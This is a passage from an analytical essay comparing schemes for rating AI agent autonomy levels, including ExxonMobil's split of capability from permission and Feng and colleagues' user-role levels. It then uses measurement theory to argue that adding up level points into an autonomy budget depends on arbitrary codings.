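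The "autonomy certificates" would record the developer's choice. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent later gained a new tool, such as one for editing a database, or moved to a new environment.

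Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to test an agent's level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its score reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least help it needed to pass.

This procedure makes the level depend partly on capability again. Suppose an agent completes 60% of the tasks alone and 80% with approvals. With the same design, it is at level 5 if the pass mark is 50% and level 4 if the pass mark is 75%. The design still matters, because an agent built to wait for approval would presumably stall in the first round. But the result also depends on how good the model is, how hard the tasks are and where the tester sets the pass mark. Two certificates would be comparable only if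 the tasks and the pass mark were the same.

### Permission and capability at ExxonMobil

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a team at ExxonMobil puts permission and capability on separate scales:

| Number | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executes a bounded task when a person calls it | Recognises patterns or does low-level reasoning |
| 2 | Gives recommendations, while people carry out all actions | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
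| 3 | Executes multi-step tasks under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete tasks that people define |
| 4 | Pursues goals that people set, within fixed limits and without step-by-step supervision | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Makes and carries out decisions under an authorised policy | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation |

Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. They then consider the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk at the highest permitted level is unacceptable, they consider lower levels, down to A1. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. The standard for acceptable risk comes from ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires, and other organisations would have to supply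 their own.

The team describes two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes requests to four specialised agents, each rated C3. Together they can take the request "find and fix data gaps", diagnose the cause and start a repair job, so the team rates the whole system C4 and warns against rating the components in isolation. The system runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt data downstream. The team thinks the same software could also work at A2, recommending repairs for people to carry out.

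The other system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, where staff have to review about 20,000 field reports a year. The team rates it C3 but allows it only to advise, at A2, because interpreting the evidence takes engineering judgement and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

These cases show that the split can work in practice, since each system runs one level below its ceiling for a stated reason. They are weaker evidence that the framework manages risk effectively, as the team claims, because the team gives no figures on errors or incidents with and without the framework.

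### Does A2 rank above A1?

At the bottom of the allowed levels, a higher number can mean less power to act. An A1 agent executes bounded tasks when a person calls it. An A2 agent recommends, analyses or proposes, but takes no other action. An agent that deletes a named file on command therefore fits A1, while one that only suggests which files to delete fits A2.

The scope of the work does widen between A1 and A2, from a "local task" to "decision support". The consequences may also become harder to contain. The team expects the person who called an A1 agent to correct any error directly, whereas bad advice from an A2 agent can distort a decision before anyone notices. On that reading, the scale ranks the scope of the agent's influence.

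The team might also use "execute" to include merely returning a result. Its examples of C1 systems include pattern-recognition models, which execute a task only in that sense. If every A1 agent is like that, A1 belongs at the bottom, but "execute" then means returning a result at A1 and changing something in the world at A3.

The order matters because reviewers move down the scale to reduce risk. If they moved an adviser from A2 to A1 because it seemed too risky, A1's wording would let it carry out bounded tasks on request, which it could not do at A2. A firm adopting the scheme could avoid this by stating that an A1 agent changes nothing outside its own output.

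From A2 upwards, the power to act rises more clearly, from none to supervised action to action within limits people set beforehand. But A3 covers several arrangements, because an agent's actions must have a person's approval, be reversible, or come with some other way to limit the damage. An agent that asks for approval before every step may therefore share a level with one that never asks but can undo everything.

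### Other rankings

Morris and colleagues proposed an earlier set of levels in 2023: AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and tests for agents, compares these levels with later schemes. Morris and colleagues rank the role the AI plays, whereas Feng and colleagues rank the role left to the user. As a result, "consultant" is level 2 and "collaborator" is level 3 for Morris and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues reverse the two.

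Morris and colleagues also expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as AI becomes more capable. They give different kinds of risk as examples at different levels. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, these risks range from over-reliance at level 1, through targeted manipulation and one-sided emotional attachment, to mass displacement of workers at level 4. It is hard to treat a person's loss of writing skills and the loss of many people's jobs as different amounts of the same harm.

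Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels and number theirs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 1 can do a single automated task, at level 2 a range of tasks, and at level 3 the majority of tasks, with input from a person on critical points. At level 4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances, and at level 5 all tasks without oversight. The definitions mix how much the agent can do with how much a person must watch or contribute. These usually change together, but an agent that could do everything and still had to ask before each step would be near the top of the scale by capability and near the bottom by oversight.

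*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had to match two of these schemes to choose the 30 products it surveyed. It required at least Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3, "intermediate autonomy", and equated that with level 2 in the user-role scheme. Although Kevin Feng, one of the index's authors, is also the first author of the user-role scheme, the match is debatable. An agent at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 does most of the work and asks for input on critical points, which sounds more like level 3 or 4 in the user-role scheme.

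A scheme that separates acting from deciding is easier to apply. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels adapted from human-factors research to study how much autonomy 448 Microsoft developers would accept from AI. At level 1 the AI has no role, and at level 2 it only suggests. At level 3 it may act, but the result takes effect only once the developer approves it. At level 4 it decides and acts unless the developer vetoes, and at level 5 it decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

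Choudhuri and colleagues single out the step from level 2 to level 3, where the AI begins to act, and the step from level 3 to level 4, where sign-off becomes optional. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI act on it. Those who identified with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions, but developers were more willing to hand over decisions on demanding tasks. These findings show what people accept, not how agents behave. Still, it would be a little surprising for different attitudes to predict the two steps if both were increases in the same thing.

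The developers described their preferences in their own words, and some answers did not fit a single level, so Choudhuri and colleagues allowed labels between levels. For example, they labelled an answer "L3–L4" if the developer wanted AI to act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto. A register of grants would be ambiguous in the same way if a manager wrote "the agent handles refunds" without saying what the clerk does.

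The number of levels is also a choice. Lassiter and Bent describe an OECD classification with four levels: the system only recommends, acts after approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts entirely by itself. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) uses three levels for medical agents. The ExxonMobil team says that other organisations may reasonably use more or fewer than its five, and suggests that some could merge C1 and C2. Merging them would lower the level number of every system above C2 without changing the systems themselves.

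### Do raters agree?

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, came closest to testing whether different people rate an agent's autonomy alike. Three researchers inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, without running them, and scored each one low, middle or high on five attributes. Two attributes concern impact: the actions the application can take and the environment it can reach. The other three concern oversight: how freely its agents interact with one another, whether they consult a person, and how well a user can see what is going on.

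The scores aren't combined into one level, and combining them would be difficult for applications such as GPT-Academic and AutoTx. GPT-Academic is more autonomous in the actions it can take, because it can run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the local machine, while AutoTx has only preset tools and runs in a protected container. But AutoTx is more independent of people, because it never consults its user and GPT-Academic always does.

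Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they agree perfectly. The overall value was 0.64, which they call substantial.

| Attribute | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| How freely agents interact | 0.67 |
| Whether they consult a person | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| What the user can see | 0.47 |
| Possible actions | 0.30 |

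The raters agreed least about what the systems could do, partly because developers can add tools that are hard to assess from the code. They agreed more about whether an agent consults a person, which is closest to what most autonomy levels rank. AutoGen has an explicit setting for this, with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". An agent set to "always" may still continue after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that seeks it only after trying several ways to find information. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

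The pilot was small, with ten applications and three raters. The 2025 AI Agent Index is larger, with 45 items of information, including autonomy level, on each of 30 products. Staufer and colleagues had a second person review every entry, and only 37 of the 1,350 entries had discrepancies to resolve. But the entries also cover things like prices and release dates, so the total is weak evidence of agreement on autonomy levels.

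No one appears to have published a study in which independent raters place the same agents in any of the single-number schemes described here. The ExxonMobil team wants different reviewers to reach consistent conclusions, but leaves the study of how their judgements vary to future work. Until someone tests whether raters agree, an organisation can't assume that two departments mean the same thing by level 3, even if both use the same scheme.

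### One invoice agent in three schemes

For example, an agent might read a firm's incoming invoices and draft the payments. It pays invoices for less than $500 on its own, but a clerk must approve larger payments first. For the small payments, the clerk can read the log or switch the agent off, but cannot cancel an individual payment. The firm cannot count on getting money back once it has left the account.

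| Scheme | Larger payments | Small payments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4: the clerk is an approver | Level 5: the clerk is an observer | 1 |
| *Separating Capability from Permission* | A3: a person approves each payment | A3 if the $500 limit counts as enough protection, otherwise A4 | 0 or 1 |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Level 3: the clerk signs off | Level 5: the clerk has no veto over a payment | 2 |

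All three schemes have five levels, and none ranks the small payments below the larger ones. They differ in the levels they assign to the payments and in the gap between those levels. On Choudhuri and colleagues' scale, the gap is two levels because agents whose actions a person can veto have their own level between sign-off and full automation. Feng and colleagues' scale has no separate level for a veto. In the ExxonMobil scheme, the gap depends on whether a reviewer thinks a $500 limit is enough to contain a mistake.

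If the firm wants one level for the whole agent, it has to decide which payments count. The whole agent fits level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, because users at that level can set the conditions for approval in advance. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme it could be at level 3, because it depends on a person for the critical payments, or at level 4, because it works alone in certain circumstances. Defining a grant as permission for one kind of task avoids part of this problem, since the two kinds of payment become two grants, but the firm still has to choose which scheme's numbers to use.

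### What an agent level leaves out

If the firm raised the limit from $500 to $50,000, payments within the limit would remain at level 5 in two of the three schemes. A reviewer at ExxonMobil might well object, but only after considering the stakes, which the firm would have to record separately from the level.

The level also doesn't measure volume. Under the original limit, the agent can send out at most $10,000 a day without approval if it makes 20 payments a day, and up to $1 million if it makes 2,000, with the same clerk, log and off switch.

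The stakes can differ even more between kinds of work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that uses already range from sorting email to cyber espionage. Feng and colleagues put Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, at level 5, and OpenAI's Operator, which acts on real websites, at level 2. The levels correctly show that Voyager needs its user less, but Operator's errors can do more harm, because they can place a real order while Voyager's only spoil a game.

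Reversibility affects an agent's level in some schemes but not others. The ExxonMobil team contrasts a coding agent that works under version control, where people can undo its changes, with an agent that sends irreversible commands to a chemical process. This difference affects whether an agent qualifies for A3, but A4 allows both reversible and irreversible actions. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an agent that needs no user is at level 5 whether or not its actions can be reversed.

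An agent's reach, meaning the systems, money and people it can affect, depends heavily on its tools and surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore rate "efficacy" separately from autonomy. They consider how much an agent can change, and whether it works in a simulation, only through people, or directly on the physical world. They point out that the same model can have a very different profile with other tools, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could be added to the rating.

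Leaving these things out would matter less if they rose with the level. Careful organisations tend to produce the opposite pattern, because they restrict autonomy where mistakes would do the most harm. The ExxonMobil adviser for oil wells is at a lower level than the system that repairs sensor data, partly because bad decisions about wells could endanger people. An agent that sorts press cuttings might also be at A2, simply because nobody needs it to do more.

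## Testing a total of level points

Suppose a firm has dealt with every problem described so far. It uses one scheme, its reviewers agree, its grants differ only in level, and each level involves people less than the level below. The levels then form an ordinal scale, but a total of level points can still be meaningless.

### Two portfolios, three codings

Portfolio A has four grants at level 3, and Portfolio B has two grants at level 5 and two at level 1. Under the usual coding both total 12, so a firm with a budget in level points could replace one with the other. Two other codings give different answers.

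| Coding of levels 1 to 5 | Total for A | Total for B | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 34 | B |
| 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 28 | 20 | A |

All three codings keep the levels in order, and an ordinal scale records only order, so the levels alone can't determine which portfolio is larger.

The statement "A and B have equal totals" is true under the first coding and false under the other two, so it fails Suppes's test for meaningful statements, which Suppes and Zinnes (1963) restate in *Basic Measurement Theory*. *Measured Inference* describes the theory behind the test as culminating in the three volumes of *Foundations of Measurement*, by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. Narens's *Theories of Meaningfulness* (2002), which Suppes (2006) reviewed in *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness*, is 472 pages long. Roberts (2009), in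 *Measurement of Pollution*, uses a simple definition of meaningfulness instead of the more sophisticated ones, and the simple definition is also enough for level points.

Calling 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the natural coding and the other two contrived requires evidence that the levels are equally spaced. Roberts accepts that some five-point scales may have equal spacing built in, in which case they are not ordinal and the counterexample doesn't apply. Suppes and Zinnes argue that if the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish the two. Similarly, a defender of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 would need an observation about agents or clerks that would come out differently if 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 were the right coding. None of the schemes for operators, drivers or agents specifies such an observation.

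On Suppes and Zinnes's definition, whether numbers may be added depends only on which recodings the scale permits. They reject the rule, held by some writers, that numbers may be added only if the things they measure can be physically combined. The total of level points therefore fails whether or not two grants can be joined into a bigger one.

### Step sizes and counts

The codings disagree because each one assumes different distances between the levels. A coding assigns the numbers c₁ to c₅ to the five levels. The first step size, s₁, equals c₁, the points counted for having a grant at all. The other step sizes are the differences between the numbers for neighbouring levels, from s₂ = c₂ − c₁ to s₅ = c₅ − c₄.

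A level-3 grant costs c₃, which equals s₁ + s₂ + s₃, so each grant pays for every step up to its own level. It follows that every grant at or above level k pays for step k exactly once. If Nₖ is the number of grants at or above level k, the portfolio's total is

total = s₁N₁ + s₂N₂ + s₃N₃ + s₄N₄ + s₅N₅

A firm can read the counts N₁ to N₅ off its register. The step sizes come only from the coding.

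| Level | Step size in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Step size in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Step size in 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 | Grants in A at or above the level | Grants in B at or above the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting B's total from A's gives 2(s₂ + s₃) − 2(s₄ + s₅). So A is larger if the climb from level 1 to level 3 is bigger than the climb from level 3 to level 5, and B is larger if the first climb is smaller. In the user-role scheme of Feng and colleagues, the result depends on whether an organisation gives up more when the user goes from operator to consultant or from consultant to observer. Their definitions don't establish which, and coding the levels as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 makes the two changes equal without any evidence.

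The formula also shows that a little extra knowledge might settle a comparison. Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the division into ordinal and interval scales is too coarse, and a firm's knowledge of its levels could well fall between the two. The firm might be confident that each step above level 1 is at least as big as the one before it, without knowing any of the sizes. B's total would then be at least as large as A's under every coding that fits this belief, with a tie only if all four steps are equal. The firm would need some reason for the belief, but not precise measurements.

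### When every coding agrees

Some comparisons need no step sizes at all. One portfolio dominates another when it has at least as many grants at or above every level. A portfolio's total is at least as large as another's under every coding exactly when it dominates the other. (A coding here is any set of numbers that rises with the level and contains no negative numbers.)

One half of the proof follows from the formula. If portfolio P dominates portfolio Q, each of P's counts is at least as large as the matching count for Q. No step size is negative, so each term in P's total is at least as large as the matching term in Q's, and P's total is therefore at least as large as Q's.

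For the other half, suppose P does not dominate Q. Then for some level j, P has fewer grants at or above that level than Q. Choose a coding in which step j has size M and every other step has size 1. Step j adds at least M more to Q's total than to P's. The other steps can reduce this gap by at most the number of P's grants multiplied by the number of other levels. If M is larger than that product, Q has the larger total under this coding, so P's total is not always at least as large.

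For A and B the product is 4 × 4 = 16, so M = 17 is large enough. A has fewer grants than B at or above level 4, so we make step 4 the large one. This gives the coding 1, 2, 3, 20, 21, under which A totals 12 and B totals 44. B has fewer grants than A at or above level 2, so we then make step 2 the large one. This gives 1, 18, 19, 20, 21, under which A totals 76 and B totals 44. Neither portfolio dominates the other, because each has the lower total under one of the codings.

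Schäfer, Dietz and colleagues (2020) prove the same result with the same formula in *The {0,1}-knapsack problem with qualitative levels*. A knapsack problem asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a limited capacity. In their version, each item's weight is an ordinary number, but its value is only a level such as "bad", "medium" or "good". An autonomy budget would instead cap the ranked quantity, but the proof still applies because it concerns only the totals of ranked items.

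A reviewer can also check dominance by pairing items from two short lists. *Multi-cover Inequalities for Totally-Ordered Multiple Knapsack Sets* (2021) defines a set P as dominating a set Q if each item in Q can be paired with a different item in P that is at least as large. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B's level-5 grants have no partner in A and only two of A's four level-3 grants can be paired with grants in B. The paper also shows that if a set exceeds the capacity, so does any set that dominates it. A firm that has refused a portfolio for being over the cap can therefore refuse every portfolio that dominates it, however the levels are coded.

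Approving another grant, or raising the level of an existing one, always produces a portfolio that dominates the old one, so the total of level points rises under every coding. But if two portfolios contain different mixes of levels and tie under the coding 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, neither dominates the other, because the dominating one would have the larger total. When a swap changes the mix of levels but not the total, treating it as even therefore depends on the assumption of equal steps. This is a serious defect in a level-points budget, since managers are supposed to use it to make such swaps.

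Unranked pairs are fairly common. Four grants can be spread over five levels in 70 ways, which gives 2,415 pairs of different portfolios. Dominance fails to rank 721 of these pairs, or 30%. With ten grants, the share is 46%. These figures weight every possible mix equally, which no real firm would, so they show only that A and B are not an unusual case.

Optimisation researchers have had to work with the same gaps. In *Shortest Paths with Ordinal Weights* (2018), police rate each stretch of a demonstration route as secure, neutral or insecure, and routes are compared by their lists of ratings rather than by a sum. *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones* (2026) converts such problems into ones with several numerical objectives.

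With this caution, there may be no single best answer. Schäfer and colleagues give an example with four items, numbered 1 to 4, where each item's weight and level equal its number and the capacity is 6. Items 2 and 4 fit, and so do items 1, 2 and 3. Every other set that fits is dominated by one of these two, but neither dominates the other. The ranking doesn't settle whether to choose the set with the level-4 item or the larger set of lower-level items, so someone has to decide.

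### Where the numbering starts

Even if the steps between levels were equal, comparisons between totals would still depend on the number given to the lowest level. One portfolio might have five grants at the lowest of five levels, and another might have one grant at the highest. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, both portfolios total 5. If they are numbered 0 to 4, the first totals 0 and the second totals 4. If they are numbered 10 to 14, the first totals 50 and the second totals 14. The steps between levels are equal to 1 in all three numberings.

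Only s₁ has changed, and s₁ is multiplied by the number of grants. A higher starting number therefore makes the total behave more like a count of grants, while with a start at 0, grants at the lowest level add nothing to the total. Published schemes start at different numbers. J3016 and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start at 0, and Feng and colleagues start at 1. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of A and B, because both contain four grants, but it can affect the ranking of portfolios of different sizes, which a firm with a growing fleet of agents has to compare.

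Suppes and Zinnes use an even smaller example, in which three objects have the values 1, 2 and 2, so the sum of the first two exceeds the third. If the scale is only an interval scale, 1 can be subtracted from every value. The first two values then add up to 1, which does not exceed the third value, now also 1. They therefore hold that it isn't meaningful to say that the maximum temperatures on two days add up to more than the maximum on a third.

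A true zero helps in some cases. As Marchant points out, calling one can of corn twice as hot as another becomes meaningful if both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. Autonomy could also be said to have a true zero, namely having no grant, but this only tells a firm where to measure from. The firm still needs to know how far a level-1 grant is above no grant. Starting the levels at 1 assumes that the step from having no agent to letting one draft replies is as big as the step from drafting to sending after approval. The scheme gives no more support for that assumption than for any other step size.

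### Adding a level

Suppose the firm adds a new level between levels 3 and 4, for agents that act unless a clerk objects within an hour. The old levels 4 and 5 become 5 and 6. Portfolio A still totals 12, but B now totals 14. If the firm instead adds a level between 2 and 3, the old level 3 becomes 4, and A totals 16 against B's 14. A and B were tied before, and now which total is larger depends on where the firm adds the new level. Neither portfolio contains a grant at the new level, and no agent has gained or lost any permission.

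The new level splits one step in the formula into two, and the coding counts each part as a full point, so every grant above the new level gains a point. Schemes do differ in this way, since Choudhuri and colleagues give the veto its own level and Feng and colleagues do not. A new level at the top doesn't change existing totals, because no grant is above it.

The firm could avoid renumbering by calling the new level 3.5. This is probably sensible, and it leaves every old total unchanged. But it only preserves the step sizes the firm happened to have when it first wrote its scheme, so it doesn't show that the old totals were right.

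### What a cap of 12 admits

Under the coding 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a cap of 12 allows both A and B but excludes portfolio C, which consists of A plus one level-1 grant and totals 13. The firm then recodes its levels as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A cap of 12 would now exclude A and B, so the firm looks for a new cap that allows the same portfolios as before.

B now totals 34 and C totals 17, so no cap can admit B and still refuse C, as the old cap did. A limit on length doesn't have this problem. A 12-foot shelf holds the same boxes when its length is given as about 3.66 metres, because changing the unit changes the number on the limit but not what fits. Recoding ordinal levels can change which portfolios fit in a way that no new cap can correct.

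The cap is still unambiguous. Two clerks who apply "no more than 12 points, with levels coded 1 to 5" to the same register will reach the same answer. The theory does not forbid the sum either. *Measured Inference* attributes to Marcus-Roberts and Roberts the view that any statistic may be calculated, but that only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. Adams, Fagot and Robinson (1965) similarly judge a statistic by the statements people make about it, and consider it appropriate if those statements pass the recoding test.

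Two statements about the same register may therefore have to be judged differently. "We are within our rule" can be true once the rule names its coding. Naming the coding is not enough to support "Our agents have less autonomy than last year because the total fell from 12 to 11." Suppose last year's portfolio was B, and this year's has three grants at level 3 and one at level 2. If the levels are coded 1, 5, 7, 8, 9 instead, the total rises from 20 to 26. The fall that the risk committee reports to the board depends entirely on the coding. A firm may still decide to set point values for its levels and enforce them, but it then has to defend those values as its own policy, because the scheme does not supply them.

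### Averages, medians, maxima and counts

Reporting an average level instead of a total doesn't remove the problem. For portfolios of the same size, the average is the total divided by a fixed number, so A and B change places under the same codings. In an example from Roberts, experts rate the loudness of machines from 1, "quiet", to 5, "extremely loud". One group of machines has ratings of 5, 3 and 1, which average 3. The other has ratings of 4, 4 and 2, which average 3.33. Recoding the ratings 1 to 5 as 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100 changes the averages to 65 and 63.33, which reverses the order.

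Averages fix one fault of totals. Suppes and Zinnes show that comparing two averages is meaningful on an interval scale, because changing the starting number shifts both equally. If the steps between levels were equal, a firm could compare the average levels of two departments of different sizes. But an average would make an odd budget. Adding four level-1 grants to A lowers its average from 3 to 2, although the firm has taken nothing away from any agent. A manager could get a level-5 grant under the cap by also requesting a dozen agents that only draft.

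Medians work better because they depend only on order. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, note that ordinal scales rule out the arithmetic mean but permit the median, or any other value picked by its position in the ranking. When the number of grants is even, however, the usual practice is to average the two middle values, which makes the result depend on the distances between levels again. B's middle values are levels 1 and 5, so its averaged "median" is 3 under the first coding, 8.5 under the second and 5 under the third, while A's is 3, 4 and 7. The firm has to choose either the lower or the upper middle grant and use it consistently. A is higher under every coding if the firm uses the lower one, and B is higher if it uses the upper one.

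Comparing the highest grants also gives a result that doesn't depend on how the levels are coded. B's highest grant is at level 5 and A's is at level 3, and no order-preserving coding can reverse that. Marichal and Mesiar collect results showing that there are few alternatives. If a summary of a fixed number of grants treats all grants alike, never falls when a grant's level rises, and picks out the same level however the firm codes the scale, it must be the level of the grant at some fixed position in the ranking, such as the highest, the third highest or the lowest.

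These summaries are meaningful, but they can't limit accumulation. If B gained a hundred more level-5 grants, its maximum would still be level 5, and its median could rise no higher than that. Of the summaries considered here, only counts both stay the same when the levels are recoded and keep growing as grants are added. Under every coding, A has no grants at or above level 4 and B has two. Suppes and Zinnes put counting on a separate "absolute" scale because it leaves no unit or zero to choose. The five counts, one for grants at or above each level, together contain all the information that the levels provide about a portfolio, and a firm could cap each one.

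A number can pass the test and still not be useful. Suppes and Zinnes allow that their condition may be necessary but not sufficient, and *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) treats usefulness as a separate matter. Roberts illustrates the difference with air pollution. An index from the early 1970s added up the mass of all pollutants, which is meaningful because mass is on a ratio scale. By that index, carbon monoxide accounted for more than half of all air pollution. But a given mass of carbon monoxide does far less harm than the same mass of nitrogen oxides. Health-based standards allowed 7,800 units of carbon monoxide and 330 of nitrogen oxides. When each pollutant was weighted by its severity, carbon monoxide's share fell to just over 2%.

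A count of grants could mislead in the same way. The count is the same under every coding, but a level-5 grant to sort press cuttings and a level-5 grant to pay invoices each add one to it.

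## Judging whether a rough total is good enough

A total of level points depends on assigning numbers to levels in a way the levels don't justify, but so do many numbers that people use successfully. Even Stevens conceded this in 1951 when, as Velleman and Wilkinson recall, he wrote that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were only ordinal, and that averaging them, although strictly improper, often led to "fruitful results". A firm could therefore accept that its total is rough and ask whether it is accurate enough for its decision.

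### Football numbers and rating scales

The best-known attack on Stevens's rules is a humorous story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor sells the numbers for a university's football shirts, and someone accuses him of giving the first-year students unusually low ones. He protests that the numbers are only labels. The statistician he consults averages them anyway and tests whether they are too low, arguing that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

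The statistician's calculation is sound because the complaint is about the numbers themselves. Similarly, if managers seem to be understating levels to stay under a cap, comparing the average level number in each department is a sensible first check, and it doesn't require equal steps between levels. But a budget total has to describe what the agents are allowed to do, and adding level numbers for that purpose is like using the average shirt number to judge how well the students play.

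Velleman and Wilkinson argue more broadly that forbidding calculations by scale type doesn't work, since forbidden calculations have often produced results that were useful for decisions. They quote the statistician John Tukey, who held that people may use results with approximate foundations if they keep the approximation in mind. They also quote Louis Guttman, who wanted researchers to state a loss function, which measures how bad each kind of error is, and then choose the calculation that minimises it. For a budget, this would mean deciding how much worse it is to admit a dangerous portfolio than to refuse a harmless one, which few firms that resort to level points will have done.

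Rating scales, with answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", have ordered categories, so they resemble autonomy levels more closely than football numbers do. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, Norman (2010) defends researchers who average such ratings. According to *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales*, he uses real and simulated data to show that the usual tests for comparing averages work on ratings and are generally more robust than tests that use only order. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position, advising researchers to check the assumptions their tests make, which rarely include a particular scale type.

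Norman argues that uneven ratings seldom spoil a statistical test's estimate of how easily chance could have produced a difference between groups. This defence concerns samples, but a register of grants lists every grant in force, so its total has no sampling error. The doubt about the total comes from the coding, and it doesn't shrink as the register grows.

### Dawes's equal weights

Research on prediction offers a better argument for level points. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviews attempts to predict an outcome from several indicators, such as a student's grades from test scores and earlier results. The standard method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes's alternative puts the indicators on a common scale, weights them equally and adds them up.

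The table shows how closely each method's predictions matched the outcomes. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how well the fitted weights did on cases not used to fit them.

| Outcome to predict | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
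| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time and better than fitted weights in two of the three comparisons, but clearly lost to fitted weights on diagnosis. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable unless there are perhaps 15 or 20 cases for each indicator. The diagnosis study had 861 patients and 11 indicators, while the Illinois study had 90 students and 10 indicators, so equal weights may have won in Illinois largely because there were too few students to fit stable weights.

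One of Dawes's examples uses only two indicators, how often a couple make love and how often they argue. Two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they made love, compared with all 12 unhappy couples. In a second study, of 27 people, the difference between the two rates correlated at 0.40 with how happy they rated themselves, although neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

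Choosing slightly wrong weights often does little harm. If two indicators X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though each sum gives double weight to a different indicator. If X and Y tend to rise together, the correlation between the sums is even higher.

This applies quite directly to level points. In the step-size formula, the indicators are the counts of grants at or above each level, and the weights are the step sizes. Coding the levels as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives every count the same weight. Dawes also recommends simple sums when nobody can measure the outcome, which makes it impossible to fit weights. A firm without loss data is in that situation, and its alternative may be a committee's unaided judgement, which did worst in every row of the table.

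Dawes also describes a choice of ammunition for the Denver police. Officials couldn't agree how to weigh stopping power against the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, so the researchers weighted all three equally and combined the weights with experts' ratings. They found a bullet that was better in all three respects than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. Because the new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, it was an improvement under any weights, and equal weights were needed only to choose among the eight.

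### False alarms, misses and reversals

Treating ranks as quantities can give the wrong answer. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles on rating-scale data in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the ranks as quantities, and Vuorre (2020), in *brms workshop*, gives the number of articles as 68. Liddell and Kruschke show that this practice can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist and miss ones that do. It can also reverse a comparison, so that the group with the lower true average seems to have the higher one. When they compared ratings of two films, the usual method and their preferred one gave strong results in opposite directions.

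Their preferred method, an ordered-probit model, assumes that the ratings reflect a continuous hidden quantity, and it estimates where one category ends and the next begins. It needs many ratings and an assumption about how the hidden quantity is distributed. A firm can't easily apply this method to autonomy levels, because the firm's register contains no evidence of how far apart the levels are.

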